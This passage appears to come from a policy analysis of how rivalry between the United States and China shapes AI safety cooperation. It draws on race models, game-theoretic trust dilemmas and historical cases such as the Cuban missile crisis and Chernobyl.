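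## How hostility changes what governments and developers choose

Officials and executives, not voters, decide how carefully a laboratory tests its models and whether a government accepts inspections. They may be more or less hostile than the public, and they also have to consider what a rival will do if they hold back. A simple mathematical model can show when hostility would change their decisions.

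### A race in which hostility costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

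The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how bad it considers a rival safely building advanced AI first. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

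Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

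Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

or complete safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. These are the results for two teams and μ = 1:

| Enmity | Safety level, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, each team knows its own | Disaster risk, all teams know all |
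|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are unknown, enmity has no effect on risk until it reaches 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds about 17 percentage points of risk, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 6. An incident could therefore increase risk more between wary competitors than between rivals who already detest each other.

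Hostility matters less when teams know their own capability, because the risk is already high. Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 then adds only 11 points to the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams in effect didn't know their capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the AI would be to build. Today's developers know much more about their own models and, from public tests, about each other's. The case in which hostility has the largest effect, where teams don't know their capabilities, is therefore probably not the most realistic one.

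The number of teams matters too. With five teams, unknown capabilities and an enmity of 1, the safety level falls to 0.2.

The model leaves out agreements, which are the subject of the fourth premise. Each team chooses its precautions alone, so the results show how hostility could make rivals more careless, but not whether it would stop them from signing an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could let teams escape the race to the bottom, and that trust, joint projects and shared discoveries could reduce enmity. They also assume that every team is equally hostile to every other, but an American company may mind losing to a Chinese competitor much more than to another American one.

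### When fear outweighs hostility

Unlike the teams in the model, real officials don't know exactly how dangerous their AI is, so an incident could change their minds about the danger as well as about their rival.

Armstrong and colleagues measure enmity as what a team would lose from a rival's success, divided by what it would lose from a disaster. Suppose two governments each think they would lose 80 units from the other's success and 100 from a disaster. Their enmity is 0.8, and if capabilities are unknown, the risk of disaster is 37.5%. If an incident only makes them more bitter, so that each now expects to lose 100 from the other's success, enmity rises to 1 and the risk to 50%. But if the incident also convinces them that they would lose 200 from a disaster, enmity is 100/200, or 0.5, and the risk falls to zero, even though they dislike each other more than before.

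In practice, the risk would not fall to zero, but this is a good reason to doubt that danger always rises with hostility. The outcome depends on whether fear of the rival or fear of AI grows faster.

Enmity can also exceed 1, if a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, but some people held such views during the Cold War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that the logic of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic bomb test.

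### How much trust an agreement needs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state has good reason to avoid a race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks), even if it fears its rival. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both are true, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The winner of a hurried race might also lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democracy.

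Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with four payoffs. Both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) If p is the chance that the rival keeps its word, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

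However, hostility can change how a government values these outcomes. Suppose a government fears being at its rival's mercy so much that it values holding back alone at −20 instead of 0. It would still prefer an agreement to a race, but p would have to exceed about 72% for it to hold back. An incident that the government blames on its rival would probably lower p at the same time as it raised this threshold.

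Katzke and Futerman describe how a frightened state could still decide to race. The state might see a 10% chance that its own project will get out of control, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, an outcome it considers equally bad. Racing then looks safer. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, but an incident that made China seem less honest could raise the 20% to 30%.

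The argument also depends on leaders believing that building superintelligence is dangerous. If they think it is safe, they may want to race even when their rival holds back, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma again. Suppose a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. Breaking a pause would then be tempting only if leaders put the chance of disaster below 10%. A scare that raised their estimate from 5% to 15% would remove the temptation, even if they remained just as hostile to their rival.

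### Relative gains and political cost

A government may also refuse a fair and honest agreement because its rival would gain more from it, as in the earlier example. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains.

How much officials worry about relative gains depends on how they expect AI to develop. If they think a small lead could turn into permanent military dominance, almost any unequal gain is alarming. If they expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, a rival's gain this year matters much less, because there will be time to catch up. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Chinese policymakers mostly take the second view, and China's most comprehensive AI plan mentions neither superintelligence nor human-level artificial general intelligence. American officials may therefore worry more about relative gains than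 Chinese officials do. A frightening incident could bring Chinese officials closer to the American view, because it would show how powerful AI is, as well as how dangerous.

Officials who seek an agreement may suffer politically at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

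Yet Bessent himself proposed the incident channel to China a few months later. Hostile language didn't prevent that, and it may even have helped. An official with a reputation for toughness can talk to a rival without looking weak, while a senator on the left gets attacked for sharing a stage with the rival's scientists. The risk of political attack may therefore affect who can cooperate more than whether anyone does. Scientists are more exposed to that risk than a cabinet member is, and they would have to do most of the joint research. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would make such research much harder and encourage secrecy.

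### When AI becomes a matter of survival

In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed securitisation theory to explain how some issues come to be handled outside ordinary politics. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures that it would otherwise have to justify, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules.

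In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a similar process in American AI policy. He argues that once officials equate leading in AI with national security, questions with several reasonable answers become questions of survival, and light regulation becomes the only patriotic option.

The theory leaves open which threat people will see. After an incident, one politician might say that China endangers America and another that AI endangers everyone. Both treat AI as an emergency, but the first wants to win the race and the second wants to stop it. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is automatically a threat to every state, since none can survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept this but point out that a state may still worry more about its rival, because it thinks defeat is more likely than extinction.

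Governments can also use the same words for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analyzed how official documents from the United States, the European Union and China connect terms such as "safety" and "risk". They found that the three increasingly share a vocabulary but still have fundamentally different regulatory systems. Two governments could therefore agree that an incident was a safety emergency and still disagree about what to do.

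### Does race language change policy?

Talk of an AI race is common. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with at least one in every policy proposal. In the same consultation, Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked for federal rules to override US state laws on advanced models.

It is harder to tell whether the language causes the policies. *Whose Voice Counts* (Karakanta, 2026) compared the topics of public submissions with those of the finished plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. The companies may have persuaded the government, the administration may have already agreed with them, or the companies may have told it what it wanted to hear.

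Some evidence supports the last possibility. In January 2025, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google's submission in March quoted those words when it welcomed the goal, so in this case at least, the government used the language first.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that businesses broadly supported American leadership and light regulation but were "far from monolithic". For example, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China while Nvidia wanted looser ones, and both could say their policy would help America win.

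Presidents have also used the need to beat China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports, while the Trump administration cited it as a reason to spread American technology as widely as possible, including by selling some chips to China. It therefore probably isn't the main cause of either policy.

The language of rivalry is most consistent in debates over domestic regulation. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the witnesses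 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She describes participants dismissing other ways of governing AI as infeasible or even anti-American. The study is good evidence of how people argued, but not of what changed any senator's mind.

Causes are even harder to identify in China. The government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and some scholars see this as an attempt to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's internal discussions are hidden, so outsiders have to guess the motive from public statements and successive drafts of the rules.

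The best evidence that race language harms cooperation with China is an anecdote from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. A Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If many Chinese officials react this way, race language weakens the people American negotiators would most want to deal with.

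Overall, the research shows that hostile language and weak regulation often occur together, and it gives plausible reasons why one might lead to the other, but little evidence that it does. There is even less evidence about the effect of incidents, since companies were already using such language in 2018, long before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that companies police each other better when a regulator backs them up. If race language does block regulation, hostility toward China could also make American developers less able to police each other, even if they get along well.

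### The case for staying ahead

Some people think a Chinese lead is more dangerous than a race. They fear that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, at home and abroad. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added the familiar argument that an American lead would allow time for safety work, and said America could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

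The race model gives this argument some support. Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, but greater hostility reduces the safety that a given lead allows. At an enmity of 1, the same lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4.

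Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could use a lead this way. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to remove its government with consequences America was willing to accept. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. And the American government would have to care enough about safety to give up some of its lead, which they see little sign of in the Trump administration. The White House safety pact and the talks with China since September somewhat weaken that last objection, though neither has required the United States to slow down.

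They also question whether China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. If it isn't, American efforts to win could start the cycle that Werner described. But several heads of Chinese companies say they want to build human-level AI, so it would be rash to assume that China will never compete.

The disagreement is partly about values, since people weigh authoritarian rule and extinction differently. It also depends on how hard advanced AI is to control and whether the rival can keep an agreement, and an incident could help answer these questions. An accident that no laboratory could have prevented would strengthen the case for an agreement, while one that the rival tried to hide would strengthen the case for staying ahead.

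### Which kinds of cooperation suffer most

| Form | How hostility damages it | How hostility could help it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Officials may not believe a warning | Mistaking an accident for an attack is more likely and more costly | More attractive |
| Exchange of safety research | Officials fear helping the rival build better AI | None wants even an enemy to lose control | Publication survives better than joint work |
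| Common standards | Whose rules to adopt becomes part of the contest | Little | More damage than the modest need for trust suggests |
| Verified limits | Inspections look like spying | Inspections are worth more when nobody trusts promises | Possible if each side can check from a distance |
| Mutual pause | Being cheated looks catastrophic | Both sides may fear a war or a rushed, unsafe AI | Damaged most |

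Warning a rival about an AI accident is the clearest example of cooperation that becomes more valuable with hostility. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals on decent terms have a 1% chance of mistaking an accident for an attack, and an 80% chance of believing a warning that it was an accident. A warning line would then prevent 0.8 mistakes per hundred accidents. If relations worsened and those chances became 5% and 40%, the line would prevent 2 mistakes per hundred accidents. It would be more useful even though the rivals were half as likely to believe a warning, and it would become useless only if they never believed one.

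Safety research can help a rival without any agreement, because a laboratory can publish it. Rendall and colleagues think that every country has an interest in spreading solutions to the problem of controlling AI, and that joint research might succeed even if treaties fail. But a method for making a model follow instructions may also make the model more useful, so hostile governments would probably release findings about failures more readily than methods that improve their rivals' products.

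Common standards require less trust than a pause, but hostility can make governments compete over who sets them. Bessent's remark about who sets the global standard reflects this, as does former White House AI adviser David Sacks's statement that winning means the world runs on American technology. Officials who think this way may oppose a Chinese proposal even if it would make everyone safer.

Verified limits face a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control generally. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they endanger its security. Hostility makes both requirements stricter, because each side wants to see more of what its rival is doing and reveal less about itself. Katzke and Futerman think that controls on AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses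 are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence projects, which would need enormous data centers that a rival could observe from outside. That would suit hostile governments, because neither would have to let the other's inspectors in. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible in the long run on widely available hardware, and satellites could not spot projects that used it.

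Hostility hurts the prospects for a mutual pause most, because it makes cheating by the other side seem both more likely and harder to survive. A pause between hostile governments would be realistic only if they could verify compliance well, or if both came to fear the AI more than each other.

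## What rival states did after earlier accidents and crises

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 each led rival governments to sign agreements within months. The American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 instead interrupted contact between the two countries.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Belgrade, 1999 | Balloon, 2023 |
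|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An American pilot died, and both countries came close to nuclear war | Deaths in the Soviet Union, fallout across much of Europe | Three Chinese journalists died, 21 diplomatic staff had injuries | None |
| Did the other side think it was intended? | Yes | No, but it blamed Soviet secrecy | Yes | Yes |
| What each side said | Each accused the other of aggression | The West criticized secrecy, and Moscow accused the West of lying | The US said it was a mistake, and China did not believe it | The US said it was spying, and China said it was a stray civilian airship |
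| What followed | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests | Two conventions, then a worldwide operators' association | Three kinds of talks stopped | The US postponed a visit, and China refused a call |
| How soon | 8 and 9 months | 5 months, then 3 years | Contact resumed after 8 to 29 months | Contact resumed after 4 to 14 months |

### Cuba

In October 1962, after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, each country's leader saw the other's actions as deliberate. President Kennedy called the installation "deliberately provocative" in his *Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba* (1962). Two days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the American blockade "outright banditry" in a letter to Kennedy, now at the JFK Library.

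Washington and Moscow also had trouble reaching each other. Some messages took as long as seven hours, according to *Time*. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers trying to work out Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters from Khrushchev.

On October 28, 1962, as he agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, Khrushchev proposed that the two countries continue talking about nuclear weapons. The United States suggested a direct communications link on December 12, and the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, and a teletype line between Washington and Moscow began working that August. Time reported that Kennedy preferred teletype to a telephone because he feared that a few heated words could start a war.

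According to *Hot Line Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), both governments had proposed rapid communication between heads of government before the crisis, the United States in a draft treaty of April 1962 and the Soviet Union in amendments that July. At the time, the Soviet Union would accept such a link only as part of a program for complete disarmament, but after the crisis it accepted the link on its own.

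*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces five years of test ban negotiations that kept failing over inspections. American officials doubted that instruments alone could distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so they wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they considered 8 to 10 visits a year sufficient, and Kennedy might have settled for 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. He told the British ambassador that the scientists who favored inspections wanted to bring spies into the Soviet Union, and he later admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

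The Cuban missile crisis made the United States and the Soviet Union keener on a test ban treaty, but they still disagreed about on-site inspections. They therefore left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect without inspections on the other's territory. Once they had narrowed the treaty, they needed only 12 days of talks in Moscow, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They and Britain signed it on August 5, 1963.

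So the fright helped two enemies reach an agreement that required little trust, but it did not create enough trust for the agreement they had originally wanted. Burr and Montford add that underground testing then became routine, which helped both countries keep developing weapons.

Besides fearing nuclear war, Kennedy wanted the 1963 test ban treaty partly to put pressure on China, which was working on its first bomb. His negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate the Chinese. China saw the talks as directed against it, and its quarrel with Moscow got worse. Sherif similarly objected that uniting rival groups of boys against an outside team would widen the conflict.

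### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident for nearly three days, and by then monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area.

Western leaders presented this partly as a failing of the Soviet system. In a radio address on May 4, President Reagan contrasted Soviet secrecy with the openness of free nations. People in the nuclear industry also blamed the reactor's design. It lacked the heavy containment building that surrounds most Western reactors, and its power could surge when its cooling water boiled away. Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, argued that Britain would not have licensed such a design.

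Western critics of the Chernobyl reactor's design were largely right, and in 1992 an international review moved some of the blame for the 1986 accident from the operators to the reactor. It was less reasonable to conclude that Western reactors were safe, since one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down in 1979.

On May 5, 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, G7 leaders called for a convention that would oblige countries to report nuclear accidents. Nine days later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accused Western governments and media of lying about Chernobyl to discredit his country. In the same television address, he proposed an international warning system much like what the G7 had asked for.

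The negotiators could work from two sets of voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published by early 1985. Experts convened by the IAEA had written them after the accident in Pennsylvania. One set covered reporting accidents that affect other countries, and the other covered how countries could help each other afterwards. Together they dealt with most of the questions that a treaty would have to settle.

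The IAEA's members adopted two conventions at a special session that ended on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to warn others if an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets terms for requesting and providing help. The notification convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

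The companies and ministries that ran the reactors took longer. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It arranges for them to inspect each other's plants, much as American operators had done among themselves since 1979. Its first chairman, Marshall, had blamed the Soviet design for the accident but evidently still thought Western operators had to help prevent another one.

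### Belgrade and the balloon

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, but the CIA had the wrong location for it. This is the closest precedent for what might have happened in 2026 if US forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report.

In Beijing, protesters broke most of the windows of the US embassy and trapped the ambassador inside. RFE/RL (1999) described the protests as the city's biggest since the Tiananmen Square demonstrations ten years earlier. *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four demands: an official apology, a thorough investigation, a detailed report of its findings and severe punishment of those responsible. President Clinton apologized several times,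 including to President Jiang Zemin by telephone on May 14. But an American envoy did not bring the results of the investigation to Beijing until June 16, nearly six weeks after the bombing, and China rejected the finding that it had been a mistake.

The Chinese balloon did much less harm, but the country that complained also considered it a deliberate act. It entered US airspace in late January 2023 and drifted across the country for a week before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. The United States said it was a spy balloon. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course and called the shootdown an overreaction, as KPBS's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reports.

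Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing the day before the shootdown. Immediately after it, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, but China refused. A Chinese military spokesman said the United States had failed to create a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

| Channel | Interrupted | Resumed | Gap |
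|---|---|---|---|
| High-level military exchanges | May 1999 | January 2000 | 8 months |
| Arms control talks | May 1999 | July 2000 | 14 months |
| Human rights dialogue | May 1999 | October 2001 | 29 months |
| Secretary of state's visit to Beijing | February 2023 | June 2023 | 4 months |
| Conversations between defense chiefs | February 2023 | April 2024 | 14 months |

The 19-month gap sometimes given for arms control talks, as in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*, starts from the last round in November 1998, six months before the bombing.

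The February 2023 balloon incident explains only part of the gap in contact between US and Chinese defense chiefs. China had already cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. In March 2023 it appointed a defense minister who was under American sanctions, which gave it another reason to refuse meetings. At their November 2023 summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and to hold government talks on AI. That agreement led to the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, 15 months after the balloon incident.

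### Why some shocks led to agreements

All four cases fit the idea that rivals are more likely to cooperate when a danger threatens both of them. A nuclear war over Cuba would have killed both Americans and Russians, and fallout from Chernobyl reached Western Europe. The bombs in Belgrade killed only Chinese people, and the balloon didn't endanger anyone in China.

Chernobyl also shows that states can have a reason to cooperate even if their reactors don't share the same fault. Marshall and others thought their own reactors were safe, but they still wanted to be warned of accidents abroad because the radiation could reach them. Similarly, American officials who believed that only a careless Chinese laboratory could lose control of an AI agent would still want to know if one was spreading over the internet.

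**Perceived intent** explains less about whether rivals cooperate after a crisis than research on blame would suggest. The Soviet Union deliberately put missiles in Cuba after assuring the United States that it would not, but the two countries signed two agreements within a year. However, the Soviet Union had removed the missiles before they signed. The United States ended its blockade on November 21 and proposed the hotline three weeks later.

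Settling the grievance also seems to have mattered after the Belgrade embassy bombing. The United States agreed in July 1999 to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries, and on December 16 agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy. A senior Chinese general arrived for defense talks less than six weeks after the second agreement. The BBC linked the return of military contacts to the compensation and to a deal on China's World Trade Organization membership, and noted that Beijing had never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. So the two governments resumed talks without agreeing on whether the harm was intended. A country whose AI system harms a rival may get further by offering compensation than by trying to prove the harm was accidental.

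**Prepared proposals** were available after Cuba and Chernobyl, and they probably made agreement faster. Diplomats probably could not have written two conventions in five months without the IAEA's guidelines. But the test ban negotiations show that a draft is not enough. By the spring of 1960, American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty and left two main questions for a summit in Paris: the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared. Like the balloon, the U-2 was one country's intrusion on another and did not create a new danger that both countries shared.

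A limited ban was also on offer in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev kept rejecting it until late spring 1963, months after the missile crisis. Why he changed his mind is uncertain. Burr and Montford give much of the credit to secret messages between the leaders and to a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt.

**Leaders willing to defy hostile opinion** is a popular explanation for the test ban, but the American public was not very hostile. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, brings together polls that asked whether a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible:

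| Date | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| January 1962 | 53% | 35% |
| December 1962 | 61% | 32% |
| June 1963 | 48% | 37% |
| August 1963 | 44% | 39% |

Americans were more hopeful two months after the crisis than before it. This is the opposite of what the third premise predicts for a frightening crisis with an obvious foreign culprit. The December question was worded slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of eight points. Relief may explain it, and so may a sense of victory, since 45% expected Soviet power to decline in 1963 and only 37% expected it to grow. An AI incident that ended in apparent defeat might leave people in a much less generous mood.

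The hope then faded during the same months that the two governments reached their agreements. By August 1963, just after the test ban was signed, fewer than half of Americans thought a settlement was possible. They still supported the treaty, by 63% to 17% in a Gallup poll cited in Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy's more serious opponents were in the military and the weapons laboratories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on continued testing, and approved the treaty only after Kennedy accepted their conditions, which included better ways of monitoring Soviet tests.

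China in 1999 is a better example of leaders acting despite public anger. Six months after the protests in Beijing, Jiang's government signed the trade deal with the United States that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. The government wanted that deal badly, and it was slower to resume arms control talks, which it valued less. If an AI incident enraged the Chinese public, Beijing could likewise continue the cooperation that benefits it most and suspend the rest in protest.

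### The trouble with four cases

With only four cases, an explanation can fit by luck. An irrelevant yes-or-no factor that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. Someone who tried ten such factors would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one that matched all four (1 − (15/16)¹⁰).

The different outcomes in these four cases may also reflect which country was involved rather than the incidents themselves. Both agreements involved the Soviet Union, and both interruptions involved China. Perhaps Beijing is readier to cut off talks in protest, which would be a bad sign for cooperation on AI safety, or perhaps the Cold War had given Washington and Moscow more practice at dealing with each other. The U-2 affair is some evidence against this, because the Soviet Union abandoned a summit over it.

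In June 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets, and their officials set up a hotline for cyber incidents the following year. Most of the explanations above would have predicted a breakdown, because the harm was deliberate and one-sided. The United States had been threatening sanctions, so pressure may have led to cooperation here, as fear did after the Cuban missile crisis.

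The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl show that enemies can cooperate after a shock, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because people remember crises that ended in treaties better than those that ended in nothing. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak complex in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident for three decades, and no treaty followed. Many near misses have probably had as little effect, and counting them would make cooperation after a scare look much less likely.

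### Whether anyone used the channels

Both governments have kept the Moscow–Washington hotline running since 1963 and have modernized it several times, so they must think it useful. Its record in crises is mixed. According to Miller, nobody used it in the tense weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Once the war began, Moscow and Washington exchanged 20 messages while working toward a ceasefire. FAS notes that the United States also used the line to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

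A hotline set up to prevent accidents can also carry threats. On June 10, 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the one between Moscow and Washington to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. President Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Four years later, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent Moscow a message on the line "to keep up the pressure".

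The United States and China set up their own leaders' hotline in April 1998, when relations were fairly good. A year later, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing, according to Lim and Kok, and the two presidents did not speak for a week. A simpler explanation for the refusals of 1999 and 2023 is that China was using silence to show its anger, rather than that governments take a channel more seriously when they have agreed on it after a crisis. Kosygin wanted something from Johnson in 1967, so he had a reason to keep talking.

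This is a problem for any incident channel between the two countries, including the one the United States proposed in September 2026, because the side that most needs an explanation may be too angry to accept the call. A line between technical staff might be more likely to stay in use during a dispute than one between ministers, since an engineer can record the facts of an accident without appearing to forgive it.

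Vague terms are less of an obstacle at the beginning. When the United States proposed the Moscow hotline, it argued in its paper that listing every situation in which the two sides might use it was neither necessary nor desirable. The two countries specified some of these situations only in 1971, in a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. That worked for two leaders who could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency, but officials deciding at night whether to report a rogue AI agent would need clearer instructions.

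Even a written threshold for reporting accidents can let a government stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion. Russia denied that it was the source, and no country reported an accident. The notification convention covers only releases that could affect safety in another country, and the levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it didn't have to warn anyone even if the ruthenium was its own.
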